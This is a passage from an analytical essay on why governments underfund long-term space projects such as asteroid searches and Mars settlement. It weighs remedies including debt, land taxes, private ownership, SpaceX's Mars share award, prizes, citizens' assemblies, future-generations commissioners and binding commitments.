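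Advance payment reduces the number of new grants only temporarily. Suppose a programme has $3 million a year and normally starts 10 grants a year, each paying $100,000 a year for three years. If it switches to paying all three years at once, it can start only about 3 grants in the first year, because 20 older grants are still owed their yearly payments. It can start about 7 in the second year and 10 again in the third. The number of new NASA grants hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so either NASA moved more grants to advance payment each year or something else was holding the number down. The Planetary Society suggests new administrative rules and the loss of staff who process the awards as causes.

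Mark Sykes of the Planetary Science Institute gives a bleaker account. Citing documents he obtained through a freedom of information request, Sykes reports that by June 2026 NASA had spent less than half of its 2025 budget for planetary research programmes, in a note that Cowing (2026) published in *FY 2025 NASA Planetary Research And Analysis Funding Cut*. His figures cover only planetary research, so both accounts could be right if NASA spent more on other fields. If they can't be reconciled, the dispute is about where the money went after Congress approved it, which has little to do with how much voters care about the future.

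The grants do resemble the old observatories in one way. Scientists have data from expensive spacecraft but fewer chances to win grants to study that data, just as Cincinnati had a magnificent telescope but no research budget.

### Which explanations survive

The White House's 2027 budget request would raise spending on Artemis from $7.8 billion to $8.5 billion, or 9 percent, and cut the rest of NASA by about 38 percent. Rivalry with China and a landing date within the president's term explain this difference much better than a general dislike of spending on distant benefits, which would give the government little reason to treat the Moon so differently.

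A Moon base may be a long-term investment, as supporters of Artemis could argue, and perhaps the first step towards a self-sustaining settlement. But that doesn't explain the hurry, because later generations would gain almost as much from a base that opened in 2032.

Congress also has China in mind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* promotes $8.3 billion for Artemis as a way to win the race to the Moon. Politicians may only be stating the reasons they expect to persuade people, and this race has drawn less money than the first. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, projects that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, against $290 billion for Apollo, both adjusted for inflation. Rivalry seems to have more influence on which space projects get money than on how much the country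 spends on space.

It can't explain why Congress protected telescopes and climate satellites as well. Congress protected other science in much the same way, so whatever moved it wasn't specific to space, and the protection isn't clear evidence that legislators care about the future more than presidents do. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the White House asked for a 55 percent cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most fields. The House committee cut the NSF by 20 percent and NASA's science by 18 percent, while the Senate's bill kept both close to their 2026 levels.

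One possible explanation is jobs, because universities and contractors are spread across the country and nearly every legislator has constituents who would lose work if spending were cut. Another is habit, because it is easier to defend last year's budget than to write a new one. MacDonald finds the same instinct in the White House of the early 1970s, where Caspar Weinberger, a senior budget official, argued that abandoning human spaceflight would send a bad signal. Weinberger didn't mind what the next programme was, and it became the Space Shuttle.

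Either explanation, jobs or habit, would protect existing projects better than new ones. NEO Surveyor fits this pattern. Few people depended on it during its 13 years as a proposal, but by 2025 engineers were building it and NASA could call it well funded. A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether legislators favour new projects that would bring work to their own districts. The votes on the stopgap, 370 to 48 in the House and 90 to 6 in the Senate, can't show which explanation is right because the stopgap covered the whole government.

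The budget fight also counts against the idea that frequent elections make politicians neglect the future. The president, who cannot run again, was keener to cut science than House members, who face voters every two years. The House did cut more than the Senate, whose members serve six years, but the Senate also needs 60 of its 100 votes to pass an ordinary spending bill, so its leaders have to compromise with the other party. We can't tell from one year's budget whether the longer terms or the 60-vote rule mattered more.

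Cost overruns and stop-start funding mainly explain why space programs achieve less with their money than they should. Apollo's budget grew tenfold in its first few years, which let engineers tackle the hardest problems early. Artemis received roughly the same amount each year for most of its history, whatever problems it faced. An overrun on one mission can also make Congress doubt the next cost estimate, and that doubt would make even legislators who cared deeply about later generations reluctant to approve funding.

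None of these episodes is a clean case of buck-passing, because each project offered something to people alive at the time. A better test would be a project with no foreign rival, no workforce to defend it and no launch to watch, such as a thirty-year study of sealed farms. Comparing what people said they would pay for such a project with what Congress spent on it would help show whether voters or institutions were at fault.

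## Choosing a remedy: making investment pay for people alive now

Apollo got funding by giving something to people alive at the time, and one group of remedies deliberately does the same. Without trying to make voters less selfish, these remedies change who pays or who gains, so that a project for later generations is also a good deal for people now. They suit projects that pass the all-generations test but fail the own-interest test. They help less when a project already passes the own-interest test but politicians get no credit for it.

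### Borrowing from later taxpayers

A government that pays for a telescope out of this year's taxes charges only people alive now. If it borrows, later taxpayers share the cost. Suppose the US government had paid for NEO Surveyor, its $1.2 billion asteroid telescope, with a 30-year bond at 2 percent interest after inflation. The yearly payment would be:

$1.2 billion × 0.02 ÷ (1 − 1.02⁻³⁰) ≈ $54 million

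With borrowing, each American would pay about 16 cents a year instead of $3.64 all at once. The engineers must do the work now either way, but borrowing spares today's taxpayers because lenders willingly provide the money and later taxpayers repay them with interest.

A 30-year bond, though, would leave people not yet born only a few percent of the bill. A child born in 2030 might start paying income tax around 2050, when most of the debt has been repaid. The bond would mainly move the cost from the old to the young. To charge later generations more, the government could keep replacing old bonds with new ones and pay only the interest, which would be $24 million a year forever. About 30 percent of the burden, in present value, would then fall after 2086. Debts have lasted this long before. British taxpayers, for example, paid interest on First World War borrowing until 2015.

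The four imaginary telescopes from the first section show what borrowing could achieve. Each costs $100 million, and the first three are worth building if everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

| Share of the cost left to later people | Cost of each telescope to people alive now | Telescopes a selfish generation builds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 1 |
| 50 percent | $50 million | 2 |
| 70 percent | $30 million | 3 |
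| 95 percent | $5 million | 4 |

If people alive now leave 70 percent of the cost to later people, they build the right number of telescopes. If they leave 95 percent, they also build the fourth telescope, because they pay $5 million for it and it is worth $10 million to them. Later people pay the other $95 million for a telescope worth $60 million to them.

Rangel's more basic objection is that a generation that can leave debt to its successors doesn't need to build anything for them first. People who won't invest in the future without compensation have every reason to take the compensation and skip the investment. A selfish voter would rather borrow $100 million for a tax cut than for a telescope worth $80 million to people alive now.

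American experience seems to bear this out. The federal government already borrows heavily and could borrow for a telescope whenever Congress liked, so lack of credit was not the obstacle when NASA proposed slowing NEO Surveyor down to save about $100 million in a single year. When borrowing fails as a remedy, the debt grows but the country gets no additional telescopes, sea walls or research.

One remedy is to allow borrowing only for lasting investments. Rangel (2002), in *How to Protect Future Generations Using Tax Base Restrictions*, describes rules that limit debt to specific capital projects, some of which voters must approve in a special referendum. Many American states have budgets of this kind. But governments can relabel ordinary spending as investment, and the rule favours things that look like assets. A stadium would probably qualify, but thirty years of research on sealed farms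 might not, because most of the money would go to salaries.

### Making land prices carry the bill

Rangel proposes changing what governments tax. Older people own most of the land and eventually sell or leave it to younger people. If a bad decision today lowers what buyers will pay, the owners lose money while they are still alive. This effect is called capitalisation. An asset's price rises today when buyers expect it to yield more later, and falls when they expect it to cost them more.

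The model has two generations of people who care only about themselves. The older generation owns all the land and votes on how much to borrow and invest. It then sells the land to the younger one, which pays off the debt and votes on any further spending.

Suppose a small town's sea wall needs repairs that would cost $10 million now or $20 million in a generation. If the current landowners don't repair the wall, the people who buy the land from them certainly will. The buyers would pay $100 million for all the town's land if they didn't also have to pay for repairs, and they spend 30 cents of each extra dollar on land.

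| | Land tax | Income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Bill left to buyers if owners do nothing | $20 million | $20 million |
| Resulting fall in land prices | $20 million | $6 million |
| Cost to owners of repairing the wall now | $10 million | $10 million |
| Owners' gain from repairing it now | $10 million | −$4 million |

With a land tax, whoever buys the land takes on the bill, so buyers subtract all of it from their offers. With an income tax, they owe the $20 million whether or not they buy land. They cut back on everything, including cars and holidays, so landowners bear only part of the loss. The owners therefore repair the wall under a land tax but not under an income tax.

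The land tax also removes the incentive to borrow. If the landowners borrow $10 million to cut their taxes, land prices fall by $10 million and they gain nothing. With an income tax, land prices would fall by only about $3 million, leaving them about $7 million better off. The selfish generation in Rangel's model therefore borrows as much as the law allows when the government taxes income.

This remedy addresses buck-passing. Unlike the pension link, it doesn't need voters to agree on a rule for punishing earlier generations, because house buyers punish them unintentionally by making lower offers.

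But in the basic model, land prices respond only to future taxes, not to future benefits. The owners repair the wall because the repair saves the buyers money. If they left the buyers something valuable that the buyers would never have paid for, land prices would stay the same. Rangel finds that a selfish generation invests nothing, under either tax, in goods that later people cannot provide for themselves. Astronomy has some of these goods, such as a measurement of an asteroid's position in 2026, which nobody in 2100 will be able to make.

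Rangel relaxes this result for goods that change how much people want land. A new road can make the land beside it more valuable, so its owners get some of the benefit. A public park can do the opposite if people who use it feel less need for a garden. Pure research doesn't change how much people want land, so the result still holds for it.

### Whether land prices would reflect anything in space

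An asteroid telescope could reduce future taxes if a later government would otherwise have to build one. Even then, its $1.2 billion cost is only about $9 per American household, and few buyers would notice that in the price of a house. If later telescopes are cheaper and better, building one now won't save later taxpayers any money.

Protection from asteroids should raise land prices, but not by much. Suppose an impact by the asteroid Bennu in 2182 would make every home in the country worthless, which is far more damage than an asteroid of that size could do. The chance of an impact on that date is 1 in 2,700, and at a discount rate of 2 percent, a dollar in 2182 is worth less than 5 cents today. Removing the danger entirely would then add less than $7 to the price of a $400,000 home.

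A settlement on Mars fits the idea worst of all. It would protect humanity exactly when land on Earth had become worthless, so no buyer would pay more for that land because the settlement existed.

*Intergenerational Fiscal Constitutions* studies whether the choice between central and local government can also help. When towns compete for residents, benefits can raise land prices too, because buyers pay more for land in a town with good schools and little debt. Rangel points out that some goods, such as research and military equipment, have to come from central government. Planetary defence is an extreme case, because people cannot move somewhere with better protection from asteroids.

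This remedy may suit satellites better. Rangel shows that taxes on other long-lasting assets in fixed supply would work like a land tax, and gives art made before the twentieth century as an example. Radio frequencies are similar, because only a limited number of operators can use them without interfering with one another. Licences to use them already sell for large sums. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a later draft of its prospectus, describes a deal to buy a set of these licences for about 262 million of its shares plus cash. The shares alone would be worth about $35 billion at the expected listing price.

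Suppose a law required the owners of satellite licences to pay for clearing dead satellites out of orbit. Every satellite an operator abandoned would add to the future bill, so buyers would pay less for licences today. The law would work best if most countries adopted it, because an operator licensed elsewhere could otherwise leave its dead satellites for others to clear.

Any such tax would be hard to adopt. Switching to land taxes immediately lowers land prices by the value of all the future taxes that buyers expect, so today's owners lose and later generations gain. Rangel (2005), in the published paper of the same name, concludes that this makes his full reform, with land taxes paying for both investment and debt, politically infeasible. A weaker version would require land taxes only for new investments. It increases investment and can do so without making anyone worse off, but it doesn't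 stop one generation from borrowing at the next one's expense.

Even the weaker version would need someone to decide which programmes count as investments for later generations. Rangel proposes that courts enforce the categories and that changing them require a large majority. Otherwise a government could move a programme to whichever part of the budget had the more convenient tax. A growing list of "exceptional" programmes paid for from income tax would be a sign of failure.

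### Private owners and what they can sell

Supporters of free markets often argue that private owners look further ahead than governments. A 70-year-old can profit from planting trees that take 60 years to grow, because a buyer will pay for the forest before it matures, whereas a president leaving office cannot sell a half-finished asteroid search.

SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, yet the share price in its June 2026 prospectus valued the company at more than $1.5 trillion. Investors were willing to pay for profits they expected many years later, which is more patience than elected politicians usually get from voters.

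But the investors were paying for things SpaceX can sell, such as internet access, launches and AI services. No company could charge people for protection from asteroids in the same way.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 adds another limit by barring countries from claiming territory on the Moon, Mars or any other celestial body. Most lawyers think this also rules out private ownership of land there, because a government must grant and enforce title to land. A 2015 American law lets US companies own and sell the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg and Japan have passed similar laws. A company on Mars could therefore sell the ice it dug up, but not the ground it had spent fifty years making habitable.

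Changing the treaty might bring more private money into settlement. Early investors could buy land cheaply and sell it to later arrivals at a profit, as American railway companies did in the nineteenth century. A settlement company could also sell places in the city, as a country club sells memberships, and some rich families might buy them to protect their descendants.

This would still leave out most of a settlement's value on the all-generations test, because the families would pay for their own descendants' safety but not for everyone else who might live if humanity survived. Land claims could also lead to conflict between countries.

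Ownership helps even less with asteroid searches. A mining company has reason to study asteroids that are rich in metals and easy to reach, and it may prefer to keep its findings secret. If a government left the search to such companies, they would probably map the valuable asteroids very well for their own use but leave the public with a poor catalogue of dangerous ones.

### Selling a long project on its early gains

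Campaigners for climate policy often stress benefits that arrive soon, such as cleaner air. Seth Baum, who helped compare refuges on Earth with refuges in space, has suggested the same approach for global catastrophes. A co-benefit is a gain to people alive now from a project whose main purpose lies in the far future. If the co-benefit is large enough, voters may pay for the project without caring about its main purpose.

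Gottlieb applies the idea to a Moon colony. The solar wind has left helium-3, a form of helium that is rare on Earth, in the Moon's soil. Some people hope to use it as fuel for fusion power, though others doubt this is practical. A campaigner could promote the colony as a source of clean energy and expect the protection against extinction to follow later.

Gottlieb objects that mining helium-3 doesn't require a colony. A small outpost with a few workers would be enough. Once it was running, people would still have to choose between spending a great deal more on a city whose main benefit would come long after their deaths and spending the money on more mining equipment. He thinks the same is true of every commercial activity in space now under discussion. Asteroid mining, for example, doesn't need a colony and wouldn't be much easier with one.

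Suppose a mining outpost costs $50 billion and returns $60 billion to people alive now. Turning it into a self-sustaining city costs another $2 trillion and returns only another $20 billion to them, so a selfish investor would build the outpost, collect the $10 billion profit and stop. Adding up all the co-benefits of a space programme can therefore be misleading, because most of them may come from the first few percent of the spending.

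Gottlieb finds it plausible that a small settlement on Mars, which might have to invent better ways to recycle water or grow food, could license its inventions to companies on Earth. But he asks why anyone would spend the income on a larger settlement. A city of a million people would not necessarily invent things much faster than an outpost of a thousand.

His objection is convincing for settlement, but it doesn't apply to the search for dangerous asteroids. The telescope that finds an asteroid threatening Earth in 2182 also finds one threatening it in 2042, and NASA would save almost nothing by ignoring the later threat. Advocates can honestly and effectively present the search as protection for people alive today, because the same observations also protect future generations.

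Research on sealed farms falls somewhere in between. Better lamps and water recycling would help farmers in dry places, but almost nobody on Earth needs the hard part, which is keeping a farm running for twenty years with nothing from outside. A company that took over the research for its commercial value would probably improve the lamps and drop the twenty-year experiment.

When the strategy fails, the early part of a project goes well but the later part never starts. The strategy can also change the project, as when senators agreed to keep Mars Sample Return as practice for a human landing. A campaign that promises cheap fusion fuel from the Moon may lose its supporters if the fuel falls short of that promise, even though the case for protecting humanity would be just as strong.

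### SpaceX's Mars award

SpaceX is the largest test so far of whether a private company will pay for the part of space exploration that co-benefits don't cover. Its board has tied a very large share award to establishing a city on Mars.

On 13 January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Elon Musk one billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts. The first part requires the company's market value to reach $500 billion, and each later part requires another $500 billion, up to $7.5 trillion. None of the shares become his until SpaceX has also established a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants. He must still work for the company when the board certifies that it has met the conditions.

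Musk is 55, so if a self-sustaining city takes a century to build, he could not stay in his job long enough to see it finished. The colony in the award doesn't have to be self-sustaining, so it could come sooner, but *Inside Musk's Trillion-Dollar IPO* noted in 2026 that nobody could yet take even one person to Mars.

The award therefore gives Musk little financial reason to build a city on Mars, and if he builds one, it will almost certainly be because he wants to. If SpaceX met every condition without issuing more shares, the billion shares would be worth about $570 billion. Even a 1 percent chance of that is worth only $5.7 billion on average, before any discount for the delay, while Forbes estimated his fortune at $839 billion in May 2026.

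He can already vote the Mars shares, although he has not yet earned them. They carry ten votes each, about 16 percent of all the votes in the company, but they add little to his control. The prospectus put his total at about 82 percent after the listing, and by the same figures he would have had nearly 80 percent without the Mars shares. His class of shares also elects most of the board, so directors he had chosen would decide whether the colony was permanent and whether it had a million inhabitants.

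The award doesn't pay for construction either, since it releases nothing until the city exists. SpaceX would have to find the money elsewhere, and its spending priorities are different. According to the prospectus, the company plans to spend the money from its listing on computing for AI, rockets and launch sites, and satellites. In the first three months of 2026, AI accounted for 76 percent of its capital spending and the whole space division for 10 percent. A separate award gives Musk another 302 million shares if the company reaches certain market values and builds enormous data centres in space, which would not require anyone to live on Mars.

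Better rockets serve all of these aims, so a settlement may benefit from money that SpaceX spends for other reasons. The company expects its AI satellites to be economical at scale only if Starship becomes fully reusable. Here the co-benefit works as its supporters hope, at least for reaching orbit.

Projects beyond orbit would require far more money than SpaceX earns. The company made a profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from growth in satellite internet and AI (Williams, 2026, *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla*). At that rate, launching the cargo and fuel for a million settlers at Starship's target price would take about 114 years of profits, leaving nothing to build the city. Faster growth could shorten this a great deal, but other shareholders would presumably want some of the profits.

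Musk's control makes such spending conceivable, because other shareholders cannot outvote him. It also makes the project depend on one person's priorities. He has already put a city on the Moon ahead of one on Mars, and in October he was considering merging SpaceX with Tesla, his car company. Whoever inherits his shares may have no interest in Mars. If critics are right that settlement would make humanity less safe, nobody outside the company can easily stop him.

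For now, the public good that SpaceX provides is cheaper access to orbit, which would continue even if the company changed owners. Protection against extinction is still an ambition. It would be a clear sign of failure if SpaceX kept passing the market values set in the award while nobody lived on Mars. At the share price in the prospectus, the company was already worth enough to pass the first three of those values.

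### Endowments and prizes

Donors can also fund public goods that nobody can sell, as they did with American observatories in the nineteenth century. Donations have been less successful in funding the search for asteroids. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a charity co-founded by former astronauts, announced plans for an infrared telescope called Sentinel, to be paid for with about $450 million in donations. It raised only a small part of the money. NASA ended its agreement to support the mission in 2015, and the foundation later abandoned it. Sentinel would have done much the same job as NASA's NEO Surveyor, so its failure suggests that donations from a few people are a poor substitute for taxes when the whole world benefits.

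An endowment helps with a different problem, which is keeping a project going after its founders lose interest or die. The donor gives a large sum once, and the project draws on the invested money. A sealed-farm study costing $100 million a year for thirty years would need about $2.2 billion up front if the fund earned 2 percent after inflation. Funding it forever would take $5 billion. Nobody would have to persuade Congress each year, but people alive now would still pay the whole cost. An endowment therefore suits donors who already care about later generations and doubt that their successors will keep paying.

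When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen at interest for 200 years. Both funds survived wars, depressions and the disappearance of the apprentices Franklin had in mind. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, even though the terms were the same, so a donor who plans that far ahead depends heavily on future managers.

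A prize pays only after someone succeeds. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable craft with room for three people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. A team backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen won it in 2004 after spending more than $20 million. Prizes suit cases where voters or donors distrust promises, because a failed project costs them nothing. However, prizes don't make anyone more willing to put up the money.

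Prizes work only for goals that contestants can reach within their lifetimes and afford to pursue in the meantime. The Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a rover on the Moon, and expired in 2018 without a winner. For sealed farms, a government could offer a prize for feeding ten people for two years without outside supplies, then a larger one for five years. Each step would be short enough for a company to attempt, and the government could require the winner to publish its methods so that later settlers would not have to reinvent them.

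## Choosing a remedy: speaking for future people and binding later governments

Prizes and endowments depend on people alive today to fund them. Surveys suggest that many people would give something for later generations, but they have few ways to show this in elections and good reason to doubt that the next government will finish what the current one starts. Some reformers would therefore give future people a representative inside government, while others would leave politicians in charge but make it harder for them to abandon a long project.

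González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, judges such reforms by their effectiveness and legitimacy. He thinks rules that constrain politicians generally do better on both counts than independent bodies. The history of official bodies for future generations gives that view some support.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill propose a permanent "futures assembly" that would advise the government on behalf of future generations. A lottery would pick 50 to 250 ordinary citizens, who would serve full time for about two years on a salary like a national legislator's. They would choose their own topics and call their own experts. Because they would never need votes or donations, they would have less reason to favour quick results. Paying 150 citizens the $174,000 salary of a member of Congress would cost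 about $26 million a year.

The government could ignore the advice, though John and MacAskill think this would hurt its reputation. Their best evidence comes from Ireland, where a citizens' assembly set up in 2016 prompted the referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion and shaped the country's climate plan. But abortion mattered intensely to living voters, and many Irish politicians were glad to let somebody else take the first step. An assembly that recommended a thirty-year study of sealed farms would not have that kind of public support.

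It is also unclear how well ordinary citizens would represent people they will never meet. When Japanese researchers asked parents to cast an extra vote on behalf of their children, a sizeable minority chose a different party from their usual one, which suggests that people take such a role seriously. But parents know their children, while citizens representing settlers in 2150 would have to guess what those settlers will want.

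John and MacAskill also suggest a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. It would apply no pure time preference and have no cut-off date. For the budget that delayed NEO Surveyor from 2026 to 2028, the statement might have included an estimate that the delay added about a 1 in 46,000 chance of an object over 140 metres wide hitting Earth without warning. About 6 such objects hit Earth every 100,000 years, and the telescope would find perhaps 18 percent of them that other surveys would miss. Legislators could have compared that risk with the roughly $100 million that the delay freed up in its first year, and if they still chose the delay, they would have had to do so in public.

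### A house with a veto

John and MacAskill's boldest proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. A lottery would choose most of its members from the voting public and perhaps some from a pool of experts. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it.

The house would set itself measurable long-term goals in consultation with an independent research institute, and members would have to justify every proposal by those goals. This would work well for asteroids, since astronomers can estimate what share of the dangerous ones they have found, but badly for a Mars settlement, because nobody can measure the risk of extinction from one decade to the next.

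A veto is also better at stopping harmful projects than at starting useful ones. The third imaginary telescope, for example, is worth its cost only if later generations count. If the upper house proposed it, the lower house could refuse. The upper house would then have to block something the lower house wanted, such as the annual budget, until the lower house agreed to the telescope. This might work once or twice, but voters who lost public services as a result would have a strong reason to abolish the upper house. Most of the space projects that might be underfunded need money, so a veto would help them only through bargains of this kind.

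John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and propose it for the coming decades and centuries. They doubt it would survive in any country today.

### Pay that depends on later judges

Members of such a house might still neglect the future, since nobody from the future could vote them out. John and MacAskill would therefore let later officials set part of the members' pensions. Tyler John develops this idea in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. The assembly of 2060 would study what the assembly of 2030 did and decide on the 2030 members' bonuses. The assembly of 2090 would then judge the assembly of 2060, partly on how well it had judged its predecessors.

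The chain is meant to make everyone in it look further ahead. A member in 2030 wants to please the judges of 2060, who want to please the judges of 2090, so the member has a reason to care about 2090 too. This resembles Rangel's pension link, but has the advantage that members would know the rule and following it would be their job, whereas Rangel's voters would have to arrive at it by themselves.

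If everyone knew which assembly would be the last, the scheme would rest on trust that this one would judge honestly without any reward, as juries do. John prefers a chain with no known end. He gives a condition for it to hold:

γ < 1 − δ

Roughly, γ is how much members value money for their predecessors compared with money for themselves, and δ is the chance that their own bonus never comes. Suppose γ is 0.2, and members have an 85 percent chance of living another thirty years. If each four-year parliament has a 10 percent chance of abolishing the scheme, the scheme has a 45 percent chance of lasting that long. Members then have about a 39 percent chance of collecting their bonus, which is enough. If each parliament has a 30 percent chance of abolishing the scheme, members' chance of collecting falls to about 6 percent and the scheme fails.

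Even if the scheme lasted, each assembly might give its predecessors the full bonus whatever they had done, expecting the same favour in return. John argues that members would feel bound by their official duty, and that a government would soon close an assembly that behaved like this. Both seem likely in the first few decades. A harder problem is that assemblies would tend to reward results they can see. In 2060, an assembly might find it easier to credit a predecessor for a new railway than for an asteroid search that had found nothing on course to hit Earth.

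### What became of the real bodies

Nobody has tried an assembly or a house of this kind, but several countries have created weaker bodies. Many of these were short-lived, according to Caney's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*.

| Body | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Delaying bills | Lasted from 2001 to 2006 |
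| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations | Suspending official orders and going to the Constitutional Court | Began in 2008; a new government reduced the post to a deputy's in 2012 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Questioning the government as a committee of parliament | Began in 1993 and still exists |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Reviewing public bodies and making recommendations | Began in 2016 and still exists |

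Israel's commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, served one term, and parliament appointed nobody to follow him. He co-wrote the best-known account of the commission's work, so it is weak evidence that the commission changed what parliament did. The commissioner did have the power to delay a bill, which irritated the legislators who had to renew the post.

Hungary's commissioner had a clearer effect. He opposed a straw-burning power plant in the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site, and the plant was never built. Winemakers also fought it, so he can't take all the credit. Like most of his cases, this was a local environmental dispute whose first beneficiaries were already alive.

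Finland's Committee for the Future has survived for more than thirty years, perhaps because its members sit in parliament and it can't block others' plans. Each government has to write a report on the future, and the committee replies to it. This keeps long-term questions in front of politicians, but it is hard to name a budget that it has changed.

John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that strong powers provoke abolition, and that reformers should begin with advice. The evidence for this is thin, and although limiting a body to advice may improve its chances of survival, it doesn't guarantee it. Viktor Orbán's government merged Hungary's other specialist ombudsmen into a single office at the same time, so it may not have been singling out the ombudsman for future generations. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission never had a veto, yet it closed in 2011. Congress abolished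 its Office of Technology Assessment, John and MacAskill's own model of a useful advisory body, in 1995, after it had produced 750 studies and even though 91 percent of congressional staff in one survey had found its reports useful.

### The Welsh motorway

The best-known decision associated with a commissioner for future generations came in June 2019, when Mark Drakeford, the head of the Welsh government, refused to build a relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport. A planning inspector had recommended the road after a £44 million public inquiry. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, had called it a "short-term, 20th century solution", and she welcomed the refusal in a statement (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

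Her objections may have helped, but Drakeford had other reasons. The Independent reported that his cabinet had already decided in April not to support the road because of its cost. According to CIHT's *Newport relief road scrapped by Welsh Government*, he also gave more weight than the inspector had to environmental damage, especially to the landscape and wildlife of the Gwent Levels. A government that was short of money and worried about wetlands could have refused the road without a commissioner.

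The refusal has also come under pressure. In October 2026 a new government led by Plaid Cymru ordered an 18-month study of road improvements (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Third Menai crossing plans revived*). It has ruled out the original route (Black, 2026, *A U-turn too far*), but the study could still lead to a new motorway, according to a BBC report quoted in *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026). The present commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Labour, which cancelled the road when it was in government, now wants a relief road (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road*). By late November Newport councillors were demanding one too, because they feared that ministers would close motorway junctions instead (Thomas, 2026,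 *Councillors demand relief road instead of junction closure ‘carnage’*).

The wider Welsh record is mixed. The commissioner's office reports in *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) that all 13 of the country's local public services boards are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before its last major report. This shows a change in what officials do, but the assessments will protect people only if someone then pays for measures such as flood walls. A committee of the Welsh parliament found that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first and that the law gives nobody enough power to hold them to account, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). Mick Antoniw, a former minister, warned that the law could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported.

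### The United Nations declaration

In September 2024 world leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations. They took note of a proposal for a Special Envoy to promote long-term thinking across the organisation, and agreed to review progress in 2028. The declaration isn't legally binding, so the envoy was its most visible practical result.

There is still no envoy. Tilbury (2026) writes in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that a senior official promised an appointment within weeks of the summit. But in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to pay for the post. The UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the organisation's finances. A companion page, *Paragraph 32(c)*, lists the first step towards the report for the 2028 review as not started, although it was due in March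 2026.

In June 2026 the General Assembly voted 153 to 1 to declare 2027–2036 a decade of strengthening peace for future generations. Xinhua's *UNGA proclaims 2027-2036 as Int'l Decade of Strengthening of Peace* (2026) adds that voluntary contributions are to cover the costs. This made the public good easy to vote for, because no state has to pay for it.

Tilbury sees more progress in the European Union, though she advises the European Commission and so isn't a neutral judge. In March 2026 the Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations and put a named commissioner in charge of it. The strategy promised an index of inequality between generations and a progress report in early 2028. So far it has mostly changed procedures. The new procedures will matter if they lead the EU to reject or rewrite a proposal.

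### Four ways to bind a later government

A commissioner can ask a government to keep funding a telescope, but a commitment device makes it harder for the government to stop. In the laboratory game, a binding vote saved pools that voluntary restraint had failed to save. Binding a country's later governments is harder because they will control the rules meant to bind them.

| Device | What it secures | How a later government gets out |
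|---|---|---|
| Target in law | A goal and a date | Misses the target and explains why |
| Multi-year appropriation | Money for a fixed period | Passes a law to take back the rest |
| Dedicated fund | A source of income | Leaves the money unspent or redirects it |
| Treaty | A promise to other countries | Gives notice, or pays less than it promised |

Targets are the easiest remedy to pass because they require no immediate spending. A 2015 British law required the government to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. In 2021 ministers cut the figure to 0.5 percent, and the law required them only to explain this to Parliament. NASA's 2020 deadline for finding asteroids, which it missed, had the same weakness.

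Targets are stronger when a court will enforce them. In 2015 a Dutch court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, and the government later closed a coal power station in Amsterdam years early to help comply. Judges would find it harder to order a country to build a telescope, because they would have to choose what to cut to pay for it.

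Multi-year appropriations address funding directly by committing money in advance. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for a ten-year programme to buy medicines against biological and other attacks, to assure companies that the government would buy the drugs once they were ready. Congress later moved part of the money to other uses, including pandemic flu, but it had to make a deliberate decision each time. If Congress had granted the full cost of NEO Surveyor at the start, the White House could not have slowed the telescope down just by requesting less money. But the telescope's cost has roughly doubled since the first estimate, so money granted on that estimate would have run out about halfway. It therefore makes sense to wait for a detailed design before committing the whole sum.

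González-Ricoy thinks dedicated taxes and funds can work because they usually come with near-term targets, which make it obvious when politicians break a promise. A yearly charge equal to 0.1 percent of the commercial satellite industry's 2015 revenue would have paid for NEO Surveyor in about five years. But a fund secures income without ensuring that the project gets finished. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent store for their waste, meant to protect people for thousands of years. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars, but politicians could not agree to finish the store, and a court ended the fee because the government had no plan for using it.

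Treaties are the only one of the four devices that can also stop countries from free riding on each other. But they are weak if countries can leave with little penalty. Canada, for example, was far from meeting its Kyoto Protocol target when it announced in 2011 that it would leave the treaty.

### Why the space station was hard to cancel

The International Space Station is the most expensive space project that an international agreement has sustained. President Reagan proposed it in 1984 at a cost of about $8 billion, and Europe, Japan and Canada signed up in 1988. By 1993 NASA had spent far more than that without launching any part of the station. On 23 June that year, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against cancelling it.

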